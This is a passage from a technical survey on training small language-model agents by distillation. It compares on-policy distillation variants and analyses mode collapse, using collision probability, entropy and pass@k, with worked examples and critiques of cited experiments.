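The researchers tested three students with a 30-billion-parameter teacher on ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld, a simulation of school science experiments. They report average relative gains over plain distillation of 21.1% in score, which gives partial credit, and 25.5% in success rate. In absolute terms, the average success rates were:

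| | 0.6B student | 1.7B student | 4B student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain distillation | 11.3% | 16.1% | 21.1% |
| Guided-OPD | 15.0% | 19.9% | 25.4% |

Each student's success rate rose by about 4 points. Li, Zheng and colleagues argue that the smallest student benefits most because it drifts furthest from the teacher. The smallest student did improve most in relative terms and in partial-credit score, which rose by 8.9, 5.7 and 4.0 points from the smallest student to the largest, but the largest student's success rate rose by slightly more points.

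The result also depends surprisingly strongly on the schedule. For the 1.7-billion-parameter student, a constant teacher share of 25%, 50% or 75% gave success rates between 14.8% and 16.1%, no better than plain distillation. Reducing the teacher's share linearly gave 17.0%, compared with 19.9% for the cosine schedule. The teacher's share under these two schedules never differs by more than 11 percentage points, so the 2.9-point gap in success rate suggests that chance differences between training runs are large.

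### Changing which turns count and what the teacher reads

TurnOPD leaves the student in control throughout and changes how much each turn counts. In plain distillation on ALFWorld, Zhou and colleagues found that the first three turns supplied nearly half of the loss, while the last third of the turns they could measure reliably supplied about 4%. Fewer attempts get that far, and the divergence there is smaller. TurnOPD gives turn $t$, with $n_t$ of the attempt's $N$ tokens, the weight

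$$w_t = (1-\alpha)\,\frac{n_t}{N} + \alpha\,\frac{1}{T},$$

where $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 1 during training. At first every token counts equally, and by the end every turn does. TurnOPD also stops attempts early, usually not before the turn by which 80% of successful attempts have finished. This removes the long tail of mostly failing attempts and gives more weight to the later turns that remain.

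On ALFWorld, a 1.7-billion-parameter student reached 86.3% accuracy with TurnOPD and 83.0% with plain distillation. TurnOPD also cut the time for 100 training steps from 4.4 hours to 1.9. Stopping early accounted for most of the time saved but left accuracy at 82.8%, while reweighting alone raised it to 85.1%. On a search task, TurnOPD cut training from 4.5 hours to 2.9 but scored slightly lower than plain distillation, 47.2% against 47.8%. The time saving is therefore better established than the accuracy gain.

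In State-OPD, the teacher scores the student's turns from a history that contains only the task, actions and observations, while the student keeps its full history. The researchers also run one complete attempt per task instead of four. They use the saved budget to sample six extra responses per state in the half of states where the student is least certain. The teacher scores these responses, but the environment does not execute them. The sampled reward applies only to what the student writes, so the extra responses let the teacher score more of the alternatives.

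*State-OPD* retests the other methods with a 32-billion-parameter teacher. The average success rates over ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and WebShop were:

| | 1.7B student | 4B student |
|---|---|---|
| Plain distillation | 18.9% | 26.1% |
| Guided-OPD | 20.4% | 25.2% |
| TurnOPD | 19.3% | 25.1% |
| State-OPD | 20.8% | 31.7% |

Here Guided-OPD and TurnOPD were slightly better than plain distillation for the smaller student and slightly worse for the larger. Each figure comes from one training run, so the differences between these three methods could be due to chance. State-OPD's gain with the larger student stands out. Most of it comes from ALFWorld, where success rose by about 12 points in both familiar and new rooms. On ScienceWorld, the changes were between −0.5 and +1.5 points.

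On ALFWorld, removing the earlier reasoning from the teacher's context alone raised success from 32.4% to 41.7%. Extra responses alone raised it to 35.4%, and the two changes together raised it to 44.6%. The student also got stuck much less often. It followed 4.3% of its failed actions with at least eight identical failures under plain distillation, but only 0.07% under State-OPD. However, it wrote 638 tokens of reasoning per turn instead of 336, which may explain part of the improvement.

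Hiding the student's reasoning from the teacher may be less useful in software work. A student might break a function as the first step of a larger rewrite. Without the student's plan, the teacher would have only the damaging edit to judge and would give it a low score.

### Distillation and reinforcement learning at equal cost

Distillation is worth its complexity only if it beats simpler uses of the same computing time. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* compares distillation with the three-turn ALFWorld continuations described above, starting from the same initial student. Computing time includes data collection and training, measured in hours on one H100 GPU.

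| | GPU-hours | Familiar rooms | New rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial student | – | 69.8% | 71.5% |
| Three-turn continuations | 0.67 | 82.7% | 77.2% |
| Distillation, one pass | 0.70 | 71.4% | 72.2% |
| Distillation, best of twelve passes | 9.9 | 73.0% | 72.9% |

Distillation was still behind after using almost 15 times as much compute. The comparison is not entirely even, because the continuation student had extra demonstrations. Distillation also gained only about 3 points at best, whereas the student models trained by Tan and colleagues and by Zhou and colleagues came close to their specialised teachers or matched them on the same benchmark. Better settings might therefore have closed some of the gap. But the ranking agrees with the SWE-bench Verified results above, where distillation also scored below teacher corrections.

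The comparison with reinforcement learning uses HotpotQA. With one-turn continuations, the student answered 50.4% of 3,000 questions correctly, at a cost equivalent to 0.37 hours on a machine with eight H100 GPUs, including teacher fees converted at $20 per machine-hour. GRPO needed 1.67 hours to pass that accuracy, and a variant called Dr. GRPO needed 2.09. These figures do not show which method would be more accurate with more training. Reinforcement learning needs no teacher, but it does need a way to check the answers.

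### Whether reverse KL narrows behaviour

The reverse KL barely penalises missing actions, so a small student that cannot copy both of the teacher's sound repairs can keep only the wrapper and still get a low loss. Zucchet and Linderman show that both divergences push a student in the same direction when it is already close to its teacher, so this argument applies only when the two models differ substantially.

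On-policy distillation usually trains the student on its own text with reverse KL, and either choice could reduce the variety of its outputs. To separate the two effects, Zucchet and Linderman trained a 600-million-parameter student on maths problems with all four combinations of text source (student or teacher) and divergence (forward or reverse KL). Reverse KL lowered the student's entropy and forward KL raised it, whichever model wrote the text. Training on the student's own text raised entropy slightly, but the choice of divergence had an effect two to three times as large. Training on its own text therefore did not reduce the student's variety, at least in these single training runs.

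*Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Jin, Min and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar loss of variety. In solutions to competition problems, 18.5% of the teacher's tokens came from positions with an entropy of at least 1.0, compared with 6.8% for a distilled 1.7-billion-parameter student.

Lower entropy matters most if it leaves the student with fewer ways to solve a problem, and the evidence that it does is mixed. Jin and colleagues also tested off-policy distillation, which trains on the teacher's text with forward KL. Averaged over their six maths benchmarks, on-policy distillation gave a 4-billion-parameter student higher accuracy per attempt (41.5% against 36.6%) but lower pass@8 (56.7% against 58.0%), which fits the narrowing argument. For the two smaller students, on-policy distillation was better on both measures. A further test with the 1.7-billion-parameter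 student changed only the direction of the divergence. Over four benchmarks, pass@8 averaged 47.9% with reverse KL and 47.3% with forward KL. This difference is negligible, since two of the benchmarks have only 30 questions each.

Reverse KL does not always lower entropy. In *Asymmetric On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the student's entropy under reverse KL first surged and then collapsed to almost zero, while forward KL kept it stable. In *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026), entropy instead exploded under forward KL and stayed stable under reverse KL. Zucchet and Linderman's simplified model offers a partial explanation. In their model, reverse KL lowers entropy only up to a point, and raises it when the teacher is too varied or too hard for the student to imitate.

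There is very little evidence on whether on-policy distillation leaves agents that work over many turns with fewer ways of solving a task. The main results for Guided-OPD, TurnOPD and State-OPD are average success rates, which don't measure this. Token entropy would be a poor substitute, because an agent can vary its wording and still take the same action. *State-OPD* sampled 16 responses from an undistilled student in each state, and all 16 led to the same action in 44% of states. When the reasoning was kept fixed and only the action was resampled, this rose to 88%, so most of the variety in actions came from the reasoning. Repeating this count before and after distillation would show whether the student's range of actions had shrunk.

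## Mode collapse: what it is, how it is measured and what it costs

*Mode collapse* means that a model's outputs concentrate on fewer kinds than some reference distribution contains, so whether a model has collapsed depends on the reference. Suppose the teacher in the library repair always writes a compatibility wrapper, and its student learns to do the same. If the student sometimes corrected the failing calls by hand before fine-tuning, it has collapsed relative to the model before fine-tuning but not relative to the teacher.

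The natural reference for a student trained by imitation is the teacher, or the teacher's successful attempts if developers filter out the failures. Many experiments instead compare the student with its own base model or an earlier checkpoint. These comparisons show what fine-tuning removed, which may include variety that the teacher never had.

### Collision probability

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measure concentration by the *collision probability*, the chance that two independent outputs for the same prompt coincide. If an agent uses strategy $i$ with probability $p_i$, this is

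$$C(p) = \sum_i p_i^2.$$

Suppose a teacher uses three strategies 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, and its student uses them 80%, 15% and 5% of the time. Then

$$C_{\text{teacher}} = 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38, \qquad C_{\text{student}} = 0.64 + 0.0225 + 0.0025 = 0.665.$$

The ratio of the student's $C$ to the teacher's is 1.75. A ratio above 1 indicates mode collapse, and a ratio below 1 means the student is more varied than the teacher. The effective number of strategies, $1/C$, is the number of equally likely strategies that would give the same $C$. It falls from 2.63 for the teacher to 1.50 for the student.

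The ratio compares only how concentrated the two distributions are. A student that used the same strategies 20%, 30% and 50% of the time would have a ratio of exactly 1, although it would have swapped the teacher's favourite strategy with its rarest. A large divergence between the two policies therefore need not show up in the ratio, but a small one does limit how far the student can collapse. Skobelev and colleagues prove that

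$$|C_{\text{teacher}} - C_{\text{student}}| \;\le\; \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_e \,\|\, \pi_\theta)}.$$

In the example, the forward KL is 0.25, so the bound is 0.50, and the actual difference is 0.285. The bound must be calculated from the true divergence on the tasks in question, and a low training loss does not guarantee that this divergence is low.

Two long texts are almost never identical, so the researchers score their similarity from 0 to 1 instead of checking for an exact match, and average the score over pairs of outputs. They applied this to computer programs by comparing syntax trees, with accepted human solutions as the reference. Before fine-tuning, four small models had ratios between 0.74 and 1.64, so some were more varied than the human programmers and others less.

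### What other measures count

Someone must sort the attempts into strategies before collision probability can be computed over them. Other metrics don't require this sorting, but they measure different things.

| Measure | What it responds to | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | Uncertainty about the next token | Varied wording can hide a single strategy |
| Embedding distance | Differences between whole texts | Style adds distance, and shared files and error messages reduce it |
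| Pass@k | Tasks that extra attempts solve | It also rises when the agent becomes more skilled |
| Strategy collisions | How often two attempts use the same strategy | The result depends on how strategies are defined |

Suppose one agent always writes the wrapper but introduces it with any of eight equally likely sentences. Another writes the wrapper in half its attempts and corrects the calls by hand in the other half, and always describes each repair in the same words. The entropy of the first agent's text is $\ln 8$, or 2.08, and that of the second is $\ln 2$, or 0.69. Measured by text entropy, the first agent is three times as varied, even though it uses only one strategy.

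Measures can also disagree in real experiments. Khan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TMS*, fine-tuned a small model on MATH, a set of competition problems. SFT raised pass@1 from 48.1% to 62.4% and pass@100 from 62.0% to 66.0%, while the entropy of the model's final answers fell from 2.45 to 0.85. They interpret the fall as mode collapse, but answer entropy can also fall because the model makes fewer errors. If a problem has one right answer, a model that always reached it would have an answer entropy of zero, even if it used a dozen different methods.

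The pass@100 scores are better evidence that SFT narrowed the model. Reinforcement learning with GRPO gave a pass@1 of 63.5%, almost the same as SFT, but a higher pass@100 of 73.9%. The SFT model therefore solved fewer problems when given a hundred attempts at each, despite similar accuracy on a single attempt.

### Dropped errors, loops and model collapse

An agent that stops making mistakes also becomes less varied, so part of any fall in entropy may be an improvement. In board games, researchers can separate this improvement from a loss of variety among optimal moves, because a solver can list all of those moves. *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (Sha, Tan and Simchi-Levi, 2026) uses tic-tac-toe and three variants of it to compare a model's entropy with the highest entropy that its accuracy allows.

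If $m$ of $n$ legal moves are optimal and a player chooses an optimal one with probability $a$, its entropy is highest when it spreads its choices evenly within each group:

$$H_{\max}(a) = -a\ln\frac{a}{m} - (1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{n-m}.$$

In a position with six legal moves, three of them optimal, a player that chooses uniformly at random has an entropy of $\ln 6$, or 1.79. A perfect player can have an entropy of $\ln 3$, or 1.10, by choosing equally among the three optimal moves. If training turns the random player into one that always makes the same optimal move, its entropy falls by 1.79. Perfect play requires only 0.69 of that fall, and the remaining 1.10 comes from dropping the other two optimal moves.

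Sha and colleagues fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter model on one optimal move per game position. Accuracy rose, but the model lost considerably more entropy than the gain in accuracy required, often before it played well. When the model also wrote out its reasoning, it chose almost the same move every time, even when several were equally good. The games are simpler than an agent's work because the model sees only the current board. An agent also sees a long history, which gives it less opportunity to memorise one action per state.

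Mode collapse also differs from getting stuck in a loop, because a loop repeats actions within one attempt, whereas mode collapse is repetition across attempts. An agent might get stuck in a different loop each time, or it might solve a task by the same route in every attempt without looping. Loops can lower token entropy because repeated text is easy to predict, so low entropy late in long attempts is weak evidence of mode collapse.

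Mode collapse differs from *model collapse*, the degradation that occurs when developers train successive models on earlier models' output. Skobelev and colleagues cite evidence that this process removes rare outputs, leaving later models no examples of them to learn from. Mode collapse can happen in a single round of training on a teacher's recordings.

### What counts as a different strategy

For an agent, two attempts can differ at several levels. In the library repair, the differences might be:

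| Level | One attempt | Another attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Command | Prints the whole file | Searches the file for the removed function |
| File | Puts the wrapper in a shared module | Puts the wrapper in the file that fails |
| Plan | Writes a wrapper | Corrects each call by hand |

Counting every difference in commands would make almost any agent look varied, even if its attempts all followed the same plan. If two attempts had an independent 90% chance of issuing the same command on each of 40 turns, they would match on every turn only 1.5% of the time.

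A coarser description can hide important differences. *From Plan to Action* (2026) assigns each action a letter from a small alphabet, so that each attempt becomes a sequence of letters showing its overall strategy. Depending on the alphabet, the wrapper and the manual correction could both be encoded as "read, edit, test".

*Same Signal, Different Semantics* (2026) is coarser still, sorting 126 configurations of software agents into five types by features such as attempt length and how much of the exploration comes early. One type typically takes 10 turns in a simple, predictable order, while another takes 40 turns in a much more varied one. These types describe an agent's working habits, so a student could belong to the same type in every attempt and still alternate between two repairs.

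The right level depends on why variety matters. If the aim is to solve more tasks with repeated attempts, differences between attempts are useful when they let one succeed where another would fail. The wrapper and the manual correction differ in this way, because the wrapper fails if it cannot reproduce the removed function's behaviour, while the manual correction fails if the agent overlooks a call. Printing the same file in a different way usually doesn't change the outcome.

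### The cost for repeated attempts

As in the earlier pass@k example, mode collapse matters when an agent gets several attempts. Suppose the wrapper works on half of a set of tasks and manual correction works on the other half, but the agent can't tell in advance which to use. An agent that chooses at random on each attempt has a 50% chance of solving any given task, so with eight attempts per task it solves 99.6% of them on average. An agent that has collapsed to always writing the wrapper stays at 50%, because it solves the same half of the tasks every time.

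Partial collapse can also make the student less likely to solve a task, even with repeated attempts. Suppose the teacher and student with three strategies face a task that only the teacher's rarest strategy can solve. The teacher uses that strategy 20% of the time, so it has an 83% chance of trying it at least once in eight attempts. The student uses it 5% of the time, so its chance is only 34%.

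This drawback matters only if the developer can run several attempts and recognise a successful one. A developer with a reliable test suite can keep a patch that passes, but otherwise someone has to choose among eight patches, and the final success rate may be far below pass@8. If the agent gets only one attempt, always solving the same half of the tasks may even be an advantage, because users can learn which tasks to give it.

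An agent that repeats one strategy and makes random errors can have as high a pass@k as an agent that varies its strategy. If the wrapper works for every task, an agent that always writes it but spoils half its attempts with typing errors also has a pass@8 of 99.6%.

### Falling pass@k during fine-tuning

Longer fine-tuning can make a model more likely to solve a problem in one attempt but less likely to solve it at least once in several. In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models with 0.5 and 2 billion parameters on 30,000 maths problems with worked solutions, for up to ten passes through the data. Pass@1 kept rising, but pass@4 and pass@32 peaked much earlier and then fell.

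The researchers sampled 100 solutions to each test problem from the larger model to see what had changed. They counted distinct answers and distinct sequences of arithmetic operations, and measured how similar the solutions' embeddings were. By all three measures, the solutions became less varied as training went on. A sequence of operations is close to a strategy, so the loss of variety went beyond wording.

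Success rates on individual problems also moved toward 0 and 100%, as with the agent that always writes the wrapper. Dang and colleagues relate this to pass@k with an inequality. If $\rho$ is the success rate on a problem, then, averaging over problems,

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{pass@}k] \;\le\; 1 - \Big(\big(1-\mathbb{E}[\rho]\big)^2 + \operatorname{Var}(\rho)\Big)^{k/2}.$$

For a given average success rate, more variation between problems lowers the bound. The agent that varies its repair has the same success rate on every problem, so the variance is zero and the bound for eight attempts is exact, at 99.6%. For the agent that always writes the wrapper, the variance is 0.25 and the bound is 93.8%, although its actual pass@8 is 50%. The inequality is exact for two attempts but can be very loose for more, so it is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

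A model that repeats the same answer wastes attempts. Across the larger model's checkpoints, the best results from ordinary sampling were 57% with two attempts and 67% with four. Submitting the model's two or four most probable distinct answers instead would have given 76% and 83%. Sampling at a higher temperature increased variety but lowered accuracy on single attempts. Averaging the weights of an early and a late checkpoint avoided this trade-off.

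Pass@k does not always fall. When Dang and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model on 114,000 problems with solutions from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, variety still declined, but pass@16 and pass@32 rose, though more slowly. A student can learn to solve new problems while losing some of its ways of solving old ones, and pass@k reflects the net effect.

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, dispute that training for reasoning generally causes this collapse. They compared three models trained with reinforcement learning, and one trained with SFT, with the models they started from. They found no consistent fall in pass@k. These are some of the changes, in percentage points:

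| Model | Training | Test | Pass@1 | Pass@5 | Pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1.1-7B | SFT | AIME 2024 | +5.7 | +10.9 | +13.5 |
| DeepScaleR | Reinforcement learning | AIME 2024 | +9.0 | +0.6 | +0.2 |
| DeepScaleR | Reinforcement learning | AMC 2023 | +6.1 | −1.8 | −1.7 |
| II-Thought | Reinforcement learning | AIME 2024 | +2.5 | −3.5 | −3.6 |

Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that pass@k fell only where pass@1 also fell, but DeepScaleR on AMC 2023 and II-Thought on AIME 2024 are exceptions. These tests have only 30 or 40 questions, so each of these falls amounts to about one question. The results are evidence against a large, general collapse from reinforcement learning, but they cannot rule out a modest one. The gain for S1.1-7B, which learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, fits what Dang and colleagues found with a strong teacher.

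All of these experiments use maths problems and compare a model with an earlier version of itself. *Scaling Generalist Data-Analytic Agents* (Qiao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports scores that allow a multi-turn agent to be compared with its teacher, DeepSeek-V3.1. The agent, a seven-billion-parameter model, learned to analyse data files by training on about 11,700 filtered trajectories from the teacher.

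| | Pass@1 | Pass@3 | Share of first-attempt failures that two more attempts rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student after SFT | 62.5% | 73.7% | 30% |
| Teacher | 70.6% | 79.8% | 31% |

The last column is the gain from pass@1 to pass@3 divided by the failure rate on one attempt. Extra attempts helped the student and the teacher about equally, whereas we would expect them to help the student less if it had become much narrower than the teacher. Three attempts are too few to reveal the loss of rare strategies, and the student may fail more randomly than the teacher, which would hide some narrowing.

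### The cost for later reinforcement learning

Developers often use SFT to prepare an agent for reinforcement learning, which can reinforce only what the agent tries. GRPO provides no training signal when every attempt in a group succeeds or every attempt fails, because no attempt scores above the group's average. For the agent that solves each task half the time, a group of eight attempts contains both successes and failures 99.2% of the time. The agent that always solves the same half of the tasks never produces a mixed group, so GRPO cannot improve it, even though both agents start with the same pass@1.

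Reinforcement learning may not restore a lost balance between good strategies. Dang and colleagues analyse a simplified problem with several equally good actions and one bad one. Without a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, both GRPO and a simpler method called REINFORCE eventually converge to a single good action. With the penalty, REINFORCE keeps the good actions in their original proportions. A student that starts by using three equally good strategies 80%, 15% and 5% of the time would, at best, keep those proportions.

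*POPE* (Qu, Setlur et al., 2026) found that an SFT start could hinder later learning on hard problems. The experiments used maths problems that a four-billion-parameter model had failed in all of its 128 attempts. Reinforcement learning without an SFT start reached a pass@16 of 32.9% on these problems. Starting with SFT on the opening of a human solution, followed by the model's own successful completion, caused a lasting collapse in token entropy during reinforcement learning, and pass@16 was only 24.5%. With complete human solutions as the SFT data, it was 12.4%.

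Lost variety may not be the only reason, because human solutions differ in style from the model's own reasoning, and imitating them could have damaged skills the model already had. High entropy alone did not fix this. When Qu and colleagues stopped SFT early, the model had high entropy but could not reliably write in either its own style or that of the human solutions. Rewarding entropy during reinforcement learning made entropy grow out of control without making more problems solvable.

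In tool use, starting with SFT can lower entropy and still be worthwhile. In *E3-TIR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained agents to use code and search tools. When reinforcement learning followed SFT, entropy collapsed late in the reinforcement learning, which they argue limits further improvement. But for all three of their base models, SFT followed by reinforcement learning scored 0.8 to 1.0 points higher, averaged over ten benchmarks, than reinforcement learning alone. Qiao and colleagues similarly found that the more passes of SFT their data analysis agent had completed, the less reinforcement learning added, but agents that were better at the start of reinforcement learning were still better at the end.

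The choice of demonstrations can change the outcome. In *ASTER*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model to solve maths problems with a code interpreter. They sorted 45,000 successful demonstrations by how often the teacher had used the interpreter, fine-tuned the model on different subsets, then applied the same reinforcement learning to each version.

| Demonstrations for SFT | Number | Rank after reinforcement learning |
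|---|---|---|
| At least nine tool calls | 4,000 | 1 |
| All | 45,000 | 2 |
| At most five tool calls | 37,000 | 3 |
| At most one tool call | 22,000 | 4 |

The model that started from the demonstrations with at least nine calls also kept a higher token entropy throughout reinforcement learning, so starting with SFT does not always lead to low entropy. Accuracy immediately after SFT predicted final accuracy poorly. In the main experiment, the model scored 54.6% on AIME 2025 after SFT, below the base model's 72.7% without tools, but reached 85.0% after reinforcement learning.

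The best subset was also the smallest. Zhang and colleagues used six passes through the data for SFT, so the model may have kept more variety partly because it had less training. Size alone does not explain the ranking, since the full set came second and the two medium-sized subsets came last. Demonstrations with many tool calls also teach the model to keep testing and revising its work, which could improve the final score even if the number of solution methods stayed the same. Counting the distinct methods before and after reinforcement learning would help separate these explanations.

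## Why imitation can narrow what a model does

The maths models that Dang and colleagues fine-tuned became less varied as training went on, and the game-playing model in Sha and colleagues' study settled on one move where several were equally good. In theory, SFT should preserve variety, because it minimises the forward KL divergence, which heavily penalises a student for leaving out anything the teacher does.

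The theoretical argument concerns an average over everything the teacher might do. In practice, developers have a limited number of recordings, usually only successful ones, and often from only one or two teachers. Each of these limits can narrow the student's behavior, and fine-tuning can also erase variety the student had before.

### Too few examples

Limited data can cause mode collapse even when training has no bias toward any action. Skobelev and colleagues show this by imagining that developers train many students, each on a fresh set of recordings from the same teacher. Let $p$ be the teacher's distribution over actions in some state, $\hat q$ a student's distribution, and $b = \mathbb{E}[\hat q] - p$ the average error across students. The expected difference in collision probability $C$, the chance that two independent outputs coincide, is then

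$$\mathbb{E}[C(\hat q)] - C(p) \;=\; \operatorname{Tr}\operatorname{Cov}(\hat q) \;+\; \|b\|^2 \;+\; 2\,p^\top b.$$

The variance and the squared bias are never negative, so both push toward collapse. The last term, the alignment, is positive if students on average give too much probability to actions the teacher already favours, and negative if they give them too little.

Suppose the teacher in the library repair writes the wrapper half the time and corrects the calls by hand the other half. Each student is trained on one recording and memorises it, so half of the students always write the wrapper and half always correct the calls by hand. Each student has a collision probability of 1, compared with the teacher's 0.5. The average over students matches the teacher, so the bias is zero and the whole difference is variance. If each student has enough recordings to end up at 60/40 in one direction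 or the other, its collision probability falls to 0.52.

The alignment term can outweigh the other two. If the teacher splits 80/20 between two options and every student is still at 50/50 because it has barely trained, the squared bias adds 0.18 and the alignment term subtracts 0.36. Each student's output is then more varied than the teacher's, with a collision probability of 0.50 compared with the teacher's 0.68.

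To measure all three terms, Skobelev and colleagues invented two languages with known probabilities and trained 10,000 small models on each. In the first language, the models started from random weights and could represent the language exactly, so any errors came from limited data and training. These models were too varied after the smallest training sets and too narrow after most of the larger ones. In the second language, the models started out favouring a few common tokens and were too narrow after training, but this initial preference explained at most 31% of the excess narrowness at any amount of data. Variance and squared bias explained the rest.

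### More data, from both directions

If limited data is the cause, more data should bring a model's variety closer to its target's, whether the model starts out too narrow or too varied. Skobelev and colleagues tested this on three large opinion surveys. They gave four models with 2 to 4 billion parameters a description of a demographic group and a multiple-choice question, and compared the models' answers with those of real respondents. Before fine-tuning, three models had median collision ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, where 1 means the model's answers are as varied as the respondents'. After fine-tuning on more than about 3,000 examples, all four models were within 10% of 1 on all three surveys.

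Fine-tuning on small amounts of data could make the results worse. On one survey, the fourth model's ratio was 0.99 before fine-tuning, rose to 2.22 early in fine-tuning, and fell again with more data.

The researchers also fine-tuned the four models on CodeNet, the collection of human-written programs behind the code comparison described earlier:

| Model | Ratio before | Ratio after | Valid Python before | Valid Python after |
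|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2B | 1.04 | 0.97 | 94.8% | 91.3% |
| Qwen3.5, 2B | 0.74 | 0.92 | 43.1% | 67.4% |
| Qwen3.5, 4B | 0.84 | 1.00 | 13.5% | 89.7% |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 1.64 | 0.97 | 99.0% | 91.5% |

All four models moved toward the human level of variety, two of them from above it. The results for the Qwen models are less certain because the comparison includes only programs that Python can parse. Before fine-tuning, fewer than one in seven of the larger Qwen model's programs met that condition.

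These experiments are strong evidence that the SFT loss has no built-in tendency to narrow a model. But their conditions were much more favourable than those of agent training. A survey answer is a single letter, and CodeNet has about 1.8 million accepted Python solutions to 3,113 problems, an average of hundreds per problem. An agent's training data may contain only one successful attempt at a task, and almost every state in it occurs only once. That is much closer to the example in which each student memorises a single recording.

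Theory gives little reassurance for long attempts either, because the forward KL divergence that limits the difference in collision probability adds up over tokens. If an output has $L$ tokens on average and the divergence per token is $\kappa$, the bound is

$$|C(p) - C(q)| \;\le\; \sqrt{L\,\kappa}.$$

With $\kappa = 0.001$ and 1,000 tokens, the right side is 1. Two collision probabilities can never differ by more than 1, so the bound rules nothing out.

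### Narrow demonstrations

More data brings the student closer to its target, however narrow the target is. If the teacher always writes the wrapper, a million recordings will train the student to do the same.

The best evidence on how the choice of data affects variety comes from Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*. They studied 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released versions from every stage of training. All 13 have 7 billion parameters, and 12 descend from the same base model along three routes:

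- **Think** starts with SFT on about 2.3 million reasoning traces from two teachers, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1.
- **Instruct** starts from the Think model after SFT and continues with SFT on about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, without reasoning traces.
- **RL-Zero** skips SFT and applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

The first two routes continue with preference training and reinforcement learning. For each prompt in 15 tasks, from summarising news to writing code and stories, the researchers sampled 16 outputs. They removed any reasoning and measured semantic diversity as the average distance between the embeddings of the final answers. The changes below are percentages of the base model's diversity:

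| | After SFT | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | – | 93% |

On a story-writing task, the final Think model's stories used more varied wording than the base model's but were more alike in meaning. A measure of distinct words and phrases rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

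Karouzos and colleagues attribute the Think model's larger loss of diversity to its having only two teachers, and advise developers who value diversity to use more. This is plausible, but the Instruct data also had different prompts and no reasoning traces, so the comparison doesn't isolate the number of teachers. Instruct training also began from the Think model after SFT, when the loss was 62%. A second round of SFT reduced the loss to 38%, which fits Skobelev and colleagues' finding that SFT can increase or decrease variety.

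Despite its broader data, the Instruct model was less varied than the Think model after SFT on two of the 15 tasks: following precise formatting instructions and answering real user requests. Preference training then removed another 23% of the diversity, and by the end of training the two routes had kept similar amounts.

### Lost errors and lost answers

Some of the lost diversity consisted of mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured how much of the decline remained when they compared only correct outputs. They call this part genuine narrowing:

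| Task | Share of the loss that was genuine narrowing |
|---|---|
| Following formatting instructions (IFEval) | 83.4% |
| Maths (three test sets) | 57–64% |
| Short Python programs (MBPP) | 38% |
| Python functions (HumanEval) | Under 10% |

The figures for code are the most relevant to software agents but also the least certain. From the base model to the final Think model, average diversity on MBPP fell by 0.202 among all outputs and by 0.132 among correct ones. That would make about 65% of the loss genuine, rather than 38%. On a measure based on program structure, the average distance between correct MBPP programs also fell substantially, from 0.93 to 0.59. The comparison with later models on HumanEval is unreliable because the base model rarely succeeded, so its correct outputs probably come mostly from easy problems.

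Errors also explain part of RL-Zero's high diversity. Its variants solved 50% to 61% of grade-school maths problems on the first attempt, against 93% for the final Think model. But among correct answers alone, diversity was still 0.110 to 0.137 for RL-Zero, compared with 0.050 for Think and 0.135 for the base model. Reinforcement learning alone therefore preserved variety that SFT removed, but the resulting models were much less accurate than Think.

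Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether reasoning before answering caused the collapse, by making the Think models answer without it. On all three summarisation tasks, the final Think model's diversity roughly doubled, for example from 0.161 to 0.323 on summaries of Reddit posts, close to the base model's 0.353. The summaries also got much worse, so this variety may not be useful. Karouzos and colleagues report that removing reasoning did not restore diversity on any task, and conclude that the collapse is in the model's weights. Their summarisation results contradict this, but the conclusion mostly holds on the other 12 tasks.

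Another limitation is that the researchers compared models only with the base model. They did not measure how varied the Think model's two teachers, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, are on these tasks, so the Think model may have copied two narrow teachers faithfully or may have become narrower than both. They also sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6, although the recommended setting for the base model is 1.0. This probably understates the loss of variety, because the base model was about 14% more varied at its recommended settings. All the outputs are single answers from one family of models, and none of the tasks requires an agent to act over many turns.

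### Neglected patterns and forgotten ones

Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, propose two reasons why SFT narrows a model. It can *neglect* rare patterns in the training data, which makes a student narrower than its teacher, and it can make the model *forget* variety it acquired in pretraining.

Neglect can happen because a rare strategy contributes little to the loss. Suppose the teacher corrects the calls by hand 5% of the time, and the student does so only 0.1% of the time. The forward KL for this choice is

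$$0.95\,\ln\frac{0.95}{0.999} + 0.05\,\ln\frac{0.05}{0.001} \;\approx\; 0.15.$$

If the action that carries out the choice is 300 tokens long and the student matches the teacher on everything else, the average is 0.0005 per token. Errors in predicting the exact wording of code and explanations could easily be larger. A student can therefore have a very low loss even though it has almost stopped using a strategy, and further training may do little to bring the strategy back.

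A student that forgets a repair the teacher never uses is imitating the teacher successfully. Forgetting is harder to justify on tasks the recordings do not cover. For example, training on library repairs might also leave the student with fewer ways to approach a slow database query, even though the teacher never demonstrated how to fix one.

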